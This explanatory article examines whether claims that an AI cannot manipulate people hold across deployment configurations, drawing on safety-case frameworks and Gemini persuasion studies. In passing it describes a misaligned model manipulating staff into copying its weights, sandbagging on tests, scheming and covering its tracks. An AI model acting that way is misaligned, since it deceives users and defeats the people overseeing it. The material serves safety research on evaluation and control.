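# How claims that an AI cannot manipulate people depend on how it is deployed

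## What a manipulation inability claim says and what a deployment configuration is

A manipulation inability claim is a developer's claim that an AI system could not manipulate people to a dangerous degree, even if the system or its user tried. Developers of large language models, the technology behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can base a decision to release a new model on such a claim. The claim may be about the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, or about one product built on those weights. The weights stay the same across products, but each product also has a deployment configuration, which is everything around the weights that shapes what the system can do. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), any memory of earlier conversations, accounts, tools, permissions and the ability to start a conversation. A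 company can change the configuration long after it has tested the weights, and whether the earlier claim still holds then depends on whether it was about the weights or the product.

### Safety cases and the place of inability

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The method emerged in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s cast doubt on checking designs against fixed rules. Under this method, a system counts as unsafe until its developer gives a convincing argument that it is safe.

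Suppose a company wants to release an assistant for household finances, and one customer, Ruth, will talk to it once a day for three months. The company worries that the assistant might talk customers into ruinous investments. Its safety case needs an objective, which defines "safe enough" as a requirement a reviewer can check, such as a ceiling on the share of customers harmed in this way. Buhl and colleagues give a far graver example, a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence supports those claims, and may include test results, expert judgement and forecasts of how much the system will improve after release. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds.

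Product changes matter most for a safety case's scope. Buhl and colleagues say the scope should specify the system and its intended setting, list which later changes the case already covers and which require an updated one, and state time limits, assumptions and excluded uses. Their examples of later changes are fine-tuning (further training, usually on a small and specific set of data) and wider access. Adding a memory feature would be another such change. In their example case, the developer includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and must write a new case once the gains exceed that buffer. They expect scope to be hard to narrow, because companies have so far released general-purpose models to many people for open-ended use.

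*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer contends that the system cannot cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer contends that measures such as monitoring, filters or isolation prevent the system from causing it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer contends that the system could do serious harm but reliably does not. In a deference argument, people rely on the judgement of AI advisors they have found credible. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from the first kind toward the last as systems grow more powerful. Anthropic, which makes Claude, called lack of capability probably the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe, in a post mostly about what to do once that argument fails.

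Clymer and colleagues set a demanding standard for the inability argument. A red team, testers who play the attacker, lists strategies by which users or the system could bring about the harm if nothing restricted them. The team then designs safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. Testers next try to make the system show its full ability, a step called elicitation. In 2024, the standard method was to fine-tune the system on human demonstrations of the tasks. The system must still fail after elicitation, and must keep failing throughout the deployment window, the period in which it operates. Because testers will miss some strategies and better supporting software can later raise performance, the developer also needs a margin of safety, a gap between the system's test performance and the level that would be dangerous.

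By the definitions of Clymer and colleagues, an inability claim must still hold if the weights are released to the public with every restriction removed. If the finance assistant cannot manipulate Ruth only because it begins each conversation with no information about her, the claim depends on a restriction. The company therefore has a control argument, even if its tests looked like tests of ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction less strictly. It calls for direct inability tests in scenarios that approximate the deployment context, which ties the result to a setting from the start.

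### Manipulation and who attempts it

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as the part of persuasion that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, such as by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting facts. An assistant that shows Ruth a fair comparison of the fees on two funds persuades her rationally. It manipulates her if it falsely tells her that the offer closes at midnight and that everyone her age has already bought. The study builds on a taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice and gives the example of a fitness coach who cites sound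 health research but also shames the client about their body.

Dassanayake and colleagues use "manipulation" more broadly, to include bribes, threats, deception and all persuasion, even by good arguments. Their taxonomy therefore counts blackmail as manipulation, while Akbulut and colleagues treat coercion as distinct, so two developers could publish inability claims in the same words about different harms.

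Tests also blur the line between manipulation and honest persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues measured how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed after a chat, compared with those of people who had only turned over information cards. They call the measure persuasive efficacy, since either honest or manipulative arguments may have caused the change. The measure errs on the safe side for an inability claim, because a system that cannot change people's beliefs or behaviour by any means cannot do so by manipulation. A high score doesn't show that a system manipulates people, since it may have persuaded them by honest arguments.

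Manipulation matters to safety cases because an AI could use it to get around other safeguards. Showing that a system cannot break into a server gives little assurance if the system can get an employee to hand over the password. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine a company that uses its own model internally, where the model has acquired goals that its makers did not intend. To get someone to copy its weights to an outside server, the model might find compromising information about an employee, promise a reward, or earn a reputation for helpfulness over many conversations and then ask for wider access. They recommend that a safety case against such an escape have separate branches for manipulation and hacking.

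The threat of manipulation can come from a misaligned model, which pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, or from misuse, in which a person directs the model at other people to swindle them or sway their votes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classifies harmful manipulation as misuse and covers misalignment in a separate section. Clymer and colleagues allow for catastrophes from either source or from both together. The two threats call for different tests. A swindler can supply the plan himself and needs little more from the model than convincing text. A misaligned model has to plan for itself, and it may also underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

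### What surrounds the weights

A conversation does not change a model's weights unless a company trains on it. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, the interface to the Claude models is stateless, meaning that the customer's software sends the whole conversation so far with each request, and the model produces the next reply from that text. The customer can insert earlier replies that the model never gave. With a newer option, still in beta, the interface stores the conversation separately from the weights and deletes a thread within an hour of its last use. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the owners leave the relevant setting on. Such training produces a new set of weights.

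The bare weights would contain no more information about Ruth on day ninety than on day one. But Ruth remembers the previous eighty-nine conversations, and any trust she has formed persists without help from the product.

Memory is stored information about a person that the system brings into later conversations. The product saves some text, such as a fact or a summary, picks out what seems relevant to a new message, and gives both to the model. In ChatGPT the sources can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. In a harmless example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user once mentions liking Thai food, and a later answer about lunch takes it into account. If Ruth mentions in week two that her husband handled the money until he died, the model's input could contain that sentence when she asks about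 a fund in week nine. An assistant without memory can exploit only what she tells it in the same conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues list retaining user-specific information among the features that can make a model more persuasive, though they mean earlier prompts that still fit within the model's input. They see little harm in personalisation by itself but are concerned that it makes manipulative strategies more effective.

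Account persistence means that a lasting account or identity links one contact to the next. On the user's side this is typically a login under which the product stores her chats, and on the AI's side it is a constant name or address by which she recognises it. Memory across sessions needs some such link, because the software can't use stored facts unless it can tell whose they are, but accounts can persist without memory. If Ruth turned memory off in ChatGPT for two months, her chats would stay in her history, and the product might create memories from them if she turned it back on.

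Outbound messaging is the system's ability to contact people when they have not asked it for anything. A language model runs only when software sends it a request, so this feature needs a timer or trigger that sends requests without the user, and a channel, such as email or phone notifications, that delivers the result. An assistant that lacks the feature has to wait for Ruth, who can end its influence by staying away. Outbound messaging lets it reach her on the evening of a bad day in the markets, and El-Sayed and colleagues list the timing of a message among the factors that affect how susceptible people are.

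Agent access is permission to act through tools. The model outputs a request in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's guide points programmers to tools that call outside services, operate a desktop computer or navigate web pages. Without such access the assistant produces only text, and Ruth would have to transfer her savings herself. With access to her email it could read her correspondence or write to her daughter for support. With access to her bank it might not need to persuade her at all, in which case the harm would no longer be manipulation.

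These features can overlap, as when a memory draws on a connected inbox. Four features that are each either on or off give sixteen configurations, and real settings vary more finely. For example, OpenAI's memory controls differ by plan, region, platform and workspace, and a temporary chat can use existing memories without creating new ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a related distinction, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Companies that follow the code must consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances, such as access to tools.

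Who chooses the configuration depends on the threat. The company chooses it for Ruth's assistant, apart from the settings she can change. A swindler who buys access through a programming interface chooses his own configuration. Because the interface accepts whatever history he sends, he can keep files on his victims and include them in that history, and the developer can't stop him by switching off a memory feature.

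### The claim in notation

Let S(w, c, p, t) be a success rate: the probability that a person from population p comes to the specified harm through the system's influence, when a system with weights w and configuration c is in contact with that person for a period t, and the system or its operator is trying. Let C be the set of covered configurations and τ the threshold. The inability claim is then

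S(w, c, p, t) < τ for every c in C.

In other words, the highest value that S takes anywhere in C is below τ. Dassanayake and colleagues give the example of 99% confidence that the success rate is under 0.1% on each test task. If each trial uses a new person and the system never succeeds, a developer needs about 4,600 trials to reach that confidence for one configuration and one population. Testing all sixteen on-off combinations separately would take more than 73,000 people. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants across nine studies, which is large for the field.

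The sentence "the model cannot manipulate people" leaves out c, so it has two readings. C may contain every configuration that anyone could realistically build, as Clymer and colleagues require, or only the configuration in the test. The wide claim implies the narrow one, but not the reverse, because adding configurations to C can raise the highest value of S and cannot lower it. When the company gives Ruth's assistant a memory, the old claim applies to the new configuration only if C already includes it. If C does not include it, the new configuration cannot make the old claim false.

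Without p, an average can hide the people most at risk. Suppose that one customer in a hundred is recently bereaved and has a 5% chance of coming to harm, while everyone else has a 0.01% chance. The average is about 0.06%, which is under a threshold of 0.1%, although the risk to the bereaved is fifty times that threshold. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a similar pattern in work by Williams and others (2025), in which models optimised for user feedback learned to target vulnerable users with harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with the rest. Akbulut and colleagues also found significant differences between the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and caution that results from one region may not carry over to another.

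If a claim omits t, readers can mistake a rate per conversation for a rate per customer. A 0.1% chance of success in each conversation comes to about 8.6% over Ruth's ninety conversations if every conversation is an independent attempt. To stay under 0.1% for the three months, the rate per conversation would have to be roughly one in 90,000. Independence is a doubtful assumption about c, because Ruth remembers earlier conversations and the assistant may have a memory too, so she could grow more trusting or more wary. The period t also differs from the time for which a safety case is valid. A case can be valid for two years but rest entirely on tests in which nobody talked to the system for more than an hour.

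There are three main views on claims that an AI cannot manipulate people. Some people hold that inability is a property of the model, so a hard enough test of the model settles the matter for every deployment configuration. Others hold that it is a property of the deployed system, so a developer must establish it again when the configuration falls outside the set the claim covers. A third group thinks manipulation safety should not rest on inability at all. Proponents of these views disagree about whether memory and repeated contact increase influence, whether outbound messaging and agent access add ways to influence people that conversation lacks, and whether a test of the strongest configuration covers features that a company adds later.

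## The view that inability is a property of the model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes close to treating an inability to manipulate people as a property of the model. The company has also published detailed results from testing its Gemini models on people.

### The case for testing the weights

The company behind Ruth's assistant might reword the system prompt one week, connect her calendar the next and add memory the week after, all without changing the weights. If every change invalidated the safety claim, the company would need a new study on people each time. Such studies need thousands of participants to rule out rare harms, so the company would probably skip some or make them too small to detect much. It could more realistically run one demanding test and repeat it when the weights change.

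A claim about the weights also covers people who never use the company's product, such as a swindler who runs the model in his own configuration or a thief who copies the weights and ignores the company's settings. Google DeepMind warns that someone with stolen or modified weights may be able to remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model or placed around it. If the weights lack the ability to manipulate people, removing the safeguards will not make the model able to do so.

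The strongest technical argument for this view is that a memory feature adds text to the model's input, and a tester can add the same text by hand. The tester could give the model a page about Ruth's bereavement, savings and worries, and see whether it can use them to talk someone like her into a bad investment. If it fails with a full set of notes, a feature that gathers the notes automatically shouldn't help it succeed. The skill to exploit the information and opportunities that features supply has to come from the model's weights.

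A safety margin extends the argument to features that nobody has simulated. Suppose tests in configuration c₀ show that S(w, c₀, p, t) is at most 0.1%, and the company considers 2% dangerous. The inability claim then holds for every configuration that raises the success rate less than twentyfold. The company doesn't have to list every possible configuration, but it needs good reason to believe that none would raise the rate twentyfold or more.

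The argument therefore assumes that the test brought out nearly all of the model's ability and that no configuration adds more than the margin allows. Repeated contact makes the second assumption harder to defend. A tester can give the model an invented history with Ruth, but cannot give a participant in a one-hour study the trust that builds up over three months of using an assistant. Either the study has to last long enough for trust to develop, or the margin has to be large enough to cover the effect of that trust.

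### Direct and indirect evidence of inability

Dassanayake and colleagues describe how a developer could argue that a model is unable to manipulate people. Their method is meant for models used internally, but it would also suit a product like Ruth's assistant. They prefer direct tests, in which testers give the model a reason to manipulate people and count how often it succeeds. Unlike many tests of dangerous abilities, these need human participants to be realistic, and comparing the model with human manipulators helps to show whether its ability is significant. As of 2025, researchers had studied manipulation in simple settings, but had not tested a model that manipulates people to disable oversight, copy its own weights or obtain sensitive data.

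Developers usually train models to refuse requests for manipulation, so a refusal in a test reveals little about whether the model can manipulate people. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version without this safety training, training the model further to bring out manipulative behaviour, or using prompts that get around its refusals. The tests should also cover a wide range of settings and people, so that the result applies to the deployment.

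Their example standard, 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%, takes about 4,600 trials if none succeeds and about 6,600 if one does. The standard suits harmful acts that people almost never do unless someone manipulates them, such as handing over a password. It can't work for changes of opinion, which often happen without an AI. In one experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, after reading only a set of information cards, 153 of 435 people switched to the investment they had initially ranked lower. A test of opinion change therefore has to compare the model with a baseline, and the developer has to decide how much extra influence is dangerous.

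Indirect evidence shows that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues propose three such abilities:

- Situational awareness is an understanding of what the system is and where it operates. For an attack inside a company, this would include which employees have administrative privileges and where the weights are stored.
- Strategic planning is the ability to form a plan with many steps and adapt it after setbacks, including across separate conversations and separate copies of the model.
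- Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and to predict how they will react.

Researchers can measure each ability with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A developer would set a pass mark for each and argue that a model scoring below it could not carry out the attack. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this argument weaker than direct evidence, because it assumes that their list of abilities covers every way a model could manipulate someone. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate them in a short conversation.

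A product can also supply some of what the model lacks. If the company gives the model access to its files, the model can look up who has administrative privileges. If the company adds memory, the model can store a plan in one conversation and retrieve it in the next. A model might fail a planning test that spans separate conversations only because it had no record of the earlier ones, so its low score would be weak evidence of how it would plan in a product with memory. Theory of mind depends less on the product, although a file of personal details would make Ruth's reactions easier to predict.

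For this reason, Dassanayake and colleagues want conservative pass marks with a buffer for improvements after release, such as new tools, fine-tuning and scaffolding (the supporting software around a model). They say developers should base the buffer on the improvements they expect, but give no figure. A developer that did not expect to add memory would have no reason to allow for it. A margin may also not cover features that nobody has built yet, but setting one at least puts the developer's assumptions about future improvements in writing, where a reviewer can challenge them.

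Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, threatens both direct and indirect evidence of inability. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest varying the setting and the signs that the model is being monitored, to see whether its performance suddenly improves. They also cite work by Tice and others (2024), who added random noise to a model's weights. Noise should gradually worsen the performance of a model that lacks the ability, but may at first improve the performance of one that is hiding it. Another method forces the model to choose between underperforming consistently and revealing its ability. Dassanayake and colleagues caution that none of these methods gives complete assurance. The risk is greater when claims about every product rely on one test, because an error in that test affects them all.

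### Google DeepMind's threshold and its rule for new assessments

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in the framework's third version. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company said at the time that it had developed a new suite of evaluations for this ability.

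Version 3.1, published in April 2026, still calls the manipulation level exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change has to occur "over the course of interactions with the model" and be large enough that it could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI.

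If a model reaches none of Google DeepMind's capability levels, the company considers the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This policy comes close to a pure form of the view that inability belongs to the model. The company considers the scope of deployment and the effectiveness of safeguards only once a model has reached a level. For some other risks, it has also set lower levels that trigger lighter measures, but it has none for manipulation. Below the manipulation level, product features therefore matter mainly through how the company tests the model.

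Google DeepMind's testing process provides some margin in two ways. The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. This margin mainly allows for the speed of AI progress. The company also seeks to test models with appropriate scaffolding, extra computing power and other additions, so that it assesses the systems people will probably build with them. If the scaffolding included a good memory and several weeks of contact, the results could apply to Ruth's assistant before anyone built it.

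Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if the company believes that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide this, staff compare versions of the model after each round of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one. They compare characteristics such as origin, size, performance on general benchmarks and modality (whether the model handles text, images or sound).

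Switching on memory would probably not meet this test. The framework defines a model by its training, and treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A memory feature involves no training, so it creates no new version. General benchmarks wouldn't detect the change either, since they measure how well a model performs tasks, not how much a user has told it over three months. A model that can recall Ruth's past conversations arguably has a "meaningful new capability", but the company would still have to believe that memory undermined its earlier reasoning, and the rule does not require it to investigate that when it launches a feature.

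Google could still reassess the product, since its framework provides for monitoring after release, and staff may run tests more often if rapid progress makes the safety buffer look too small. The framework also treats some abilities as belonging to systems. Google DeepMind expects AI to speed up AI research through systems of models integrated with workflows, "rather than the model alone". If the company treated manipulation the same way, a change to the system could matter even when the model stayed the same. As written, the rule is sound for memory only if the original tests covered memory or left enough margin for it.

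### The tests of Gemini 3 Pro

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour but did not reach the manipulation level. The evidence came mainly from a study of 610 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 421 chatted with a model that was instructed to persuade them and could use a set of manipulative techniques. The other 189 read cards with common arguments on the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had significantly more influence than the cards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and the results did not come near the alert threshold.

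The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models were equally persuasive. Even with 421 people per model, about half of whom showed the outcome, the study would have had only an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point gap. Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, but saw no evidence that this made it more effective. The company says it allows for the limits of its tests and threat models, and treats a model as possibly dangerous if it can't rule out that the model has reached a capability level.

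The much larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, published in March 2026, extends this work on Gemini 3 Pro to 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health. After participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, the researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to read cards and the rest to exchange at least five rounds of messages with the model. Both the cards and the model favoured one side.

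The two chat groups differed only in the model's system prompt. Both prompts gave the model a covert goal, so it was never a neutral assistant. The prompt in the explicitly steered condition also included instructions to use specific manipulative cues, while the prompt in the non-explicitly steered condition included instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

After the chat, participants rated their opinion again and made small decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiment, the closest to Ruth's situation, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safer and a riskier fund. They could then ask to see a professional adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiment, they chose between two supplements, and could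 ask for health advice or spend their bonus on a trial. The researchers made up the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a person as having "strengthened" their preference if they moved at least half of the remaining distance toward the end of the scale they already favoured, and as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or cards supported. They compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance experiments, 316 people in the explicitly steered group strengthened their initial preference and 328 did not, so the odds were about 0.96. In the card group, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were about 0.20. The ratio of the two odds is 4.76. The share who strengthened their preference was 49%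 in the steered group and 17% in the card group.

The table gives the odds ratios from Akbulut and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. A ratio of 1 means that the chat and the cards had the same effect.

| Subject | Steering | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Petition or request for advice | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Explicit | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
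| Public policy | Non-explicit | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Finance | Non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Explicit | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
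| Health | Non-explicit | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Compared with the cards, the model had the most influence in finance and the least in health. But the cards alone strengthened the preferences of 58% of people in health, which left the model little room to do better. A larger share of people strengthened their preference after the explicitly steered chat in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strong baseline may partly explain the model's smaller influence in health. A developer could therefore make the same model look more or less able to manipulate people by choosing a different comparison.

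These experiments also bear on whether configuration matters, because the weights stayed the same while a few paragraphs of the system prompt changed. In public policy, the two prompts produced no significant difference in outcomes, which favours the view that inability belongs to the model. In health, 55% of people flipped their preference under explicit steering and 41% under non-explicit steering, a statistically significant gap. A test with only the non-explicit prompt would have found the model no better than the cards in health.

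The prompt affected how often the model used manipulative language more than it affected how much the model influenced people. Another AI model, acting as a judge, found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These figures cover only public policy, and the judge agreed with human raters on 57% of difficult examples, although it did much better on clear ones. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on an opposing group with more. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeds. How well it succeeds matters more for a claim that a model cannot manipulate people.

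### What the tests covered

The participants chatted with the model by text in one sitting. The model had a system prompt and the conversation so far, and the published design mentions no memory of earlier conversations, tools or means of contacting people afterwards. In the notation of the previous section, c was a bare chat with a persuasive prompt, t was a single session and p was a sample of online study participants in three countries. A claim that covers Ruth's assistant would require either a test closer to her situation or a margin large enough to allow for the differences.

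The study may have overstated the model's influence. The researchers did not let participants leave their browser window, so that nobody could look up the invented organisations, whereas Ruth could search for the fund or call her daughter. The cards were also a weaker baseline than a skilled human salesman, and the framework measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, where there are many skilled salesmen.

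In other respects, the study may have understated the model's ability to manipulate people. Ethical rules limited the instructions Akbulut and colleagues could give the model when it talked with people, and they used more adversarial ones in simulated conversations with another AI. They also suggest that the model's built-in safety guardrails may have contributed to its weak results in health. If so, those results are partly due to the guardrails rather than inability, a possibility Dassanayake and colleagues wanted to exclude by testing a version without safety training. The assumption that the test brought out nearly all of the model's ability is therefore doubtful even for a bare chat.

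Akbulut and colleagues also note that their study involved no real harm, left out manipulation of groups and of society at large, and did not test the use of AI to write deceptive material for other campaigns. The last omission matters because Ruth's swindler might only want the model to write his emails. They leave for future work sound and video, highly personalised attempts on vulnerable people, and settings such as companionship, romance and mental health. In a post about the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. She says Google DeepMind will next investigate the role of images, audio, video and agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to act through tools.

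The wording of the manipulation level covers more than these tests did. The level concerns "high stakes contexts", and the experiments chose suitable topics but put only a few dollars at risk. It also refers to substantial change in behaviour, but the study measured behaviour immediately after the chat, so it could not show whether people would act differently a week later. Most importantly, the level refers to change "over the course of interactions". That phrase could mean several messages in one conversation, which the study tested, or a series of conversations over months, which it didn't. On the longer reading, the level covers a product with memory, and the published evidence on Gemini 3 Pro doesn't address such a product.

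Google DeepMind may still be right about Gemini 3 Pro. Changing how people divide an imaginary $1,000 is far from causing severe harm on a large scale, and memory and repeated contact may not add enough influence to close that gap. But the size of the gap is a matter of expert judgement. The company reported that the results were not near the alert threshold but didn't state the threshold in the text, so outside readers can't work out how much influence a new feature could add before the conclusion fails.

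Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series. In July 2026, however, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models pose a further problem for the kind of comparison made in 2025. If a company tests each new model in the same bare chat as the last, it learns how a change in the weights affects influence, but not what memory adds to either model. A company could add memory between releases and find no difference between the two models in the chat, even though the product's influence on someone like Ruth had grown.

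## The view that inability is a property of the deployed system

Researchers who treat inability as a property of the deployed system argue that memory, tools and permissions help determine what an AI can do, so a developer can show inability only for a specified system in a specified setting. They would want a new full assessment if a developer added memory to a product. Under Google DeepMind's framework, that change would probably not prompt one, because the weights stay the same.

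### Why safety may depend on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety questions make no sense without specifying the context in which people will use the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. Any colleague could send the same text. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never sees. To be sure of not helping criminals, the model would have to refuse to write emails for anyone, including honest marketers.

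The same problem arises when a criminal asks for accurate text. A propagandist can have a model summarise a news story correctly and then add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false information did. Ruth's swindler could ask for a friendly letter introducing a fund to a recently widowed customer, and an honest adviser might ask for the same letter.

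This argument mainly shows that a model cannot refuse the right requests, which is different from inability. A model that could not write a persuasive letter would be no use to the swindler in any product. But a model that writes good letters for honest advisers can also write them for swindlers, so its developer can hardly claim inability for that use. The developer would need a control argument, which relies on obstacles outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences at the point where attackers use the output, such as email scanners. They also suggest monitoring accounts, since hundreds of requests can reveal a pattern that one request does not.

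Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to build the tools that attackers might build, such as a bot that can hold a persuasive political conversation over a long period. Such a bot needs software around the model to keep the conversation going, so the test would measure a system rather than the model alone. They doubt that developers would build one willingly, because a developer that found its model useful for this purpose might have no way to fix the problem. They would rather have outside testers lead the work.

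Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. Cullen's objection is about where to put safeguards, so someone could accept it and still think a developer must test the whole system before claiming inability. On ability itself, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that the capabilities of powerful AI systems increasingly come from their scaffolding and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the underlying models.

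### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, offer a vocabulary for saying which abilities a configuration affects. They call the resources and opportunities that a system has for influencing the world its affordances. Internet access is an affordance, and so is a large number of users. They then distinguish three kinds of capability:

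- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if it had any affordances one cares to imagine. If Ruth's assistant can write a message that would frighten her daughter into lending money, it has this capability even while its files sit on a disk and nobody runs it.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system can do now, with its present affordances. An assistant confined to a chat window can frighten Ruth, but it can't write to her daughter.
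- Reachable capabilities also include what the system could do after gaining further affordances from its present position. If the assistant can talk Ruth into connecting her email account, then frightening her daughter is a reachable capability.

Manipulation is unusual in this scheme because it can be both the harm and the means of gaining new affordances. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. Because the system might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large even though its contextual capabilities would be small.

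A claim about a deployed system therefore has to cover more than the configuration at launch. Let R(c) be the set of configurations that the system could bring about starting from c, including c itself. The claim for a product launched in configuration c then requires

S(w, c′, p, t) < τ for every c′ in R(c).

If the company tests the assistant without email but lets Ruth connect her inbox with one click, it has tested c but not all of R(c). A claim about the product can be much narrower than a claim about the weights, but it has to cover more than the features available on launch day.

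The vocabulary also separates memory from the other features. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and retrieval databases (stores of text that software searches for material to give the model) as part of the AI system. In their example, a model with no skill in hacking might acquire some from a hacking manual in its system prompt. Changing the prompt or the database can therefore change a system's absolute capabilities without changing the weights. A product's memory works much like a retrieval database, so on this account it can change absolute capabilities too. Email access and outbound messaging are affordances, which expand the system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leave its absolute capabilities unchanged.

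The model-level reply is that a tester can add the same text by hand, but this works only if the tester guesses well what the memory will contain. Sharkey and colleagues note that auditors can check a prebuilt database once, but must keep checking one that grows during use. The memory of Ruth's assistant would grow during use.

They recommend auditing every proposal to widen a system's affordances, and auditing again when its prompts or databases change, with more demanding audits as absolute capabilities or affordances increase. They also warn that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one, which is a problem for inability claims of any scope.

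### The external review of a scheming case

The most detailed argument for assessing the whole system comes from a review of a safety case about scheming rather than manipulation. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind published the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), as an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro used inside the company.

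Phuong and colleagues contend that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. They use test tasks to argue that the model they tested lacks at least one of these abilities. Five tasks measured stealth, for example by checking whether the model could cover its tracks. Eleven measured situational awareness, mostly by checking whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its work.

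*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews this case. It was written by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that co-author Robin Bloomfield had developed with John Rushby. The method separates claims, arguments and evidence, and reviewers search for "defeaters", which are doubts that could overturn a conclusion. A case succeeds when no credible doubt remains that would change the result.

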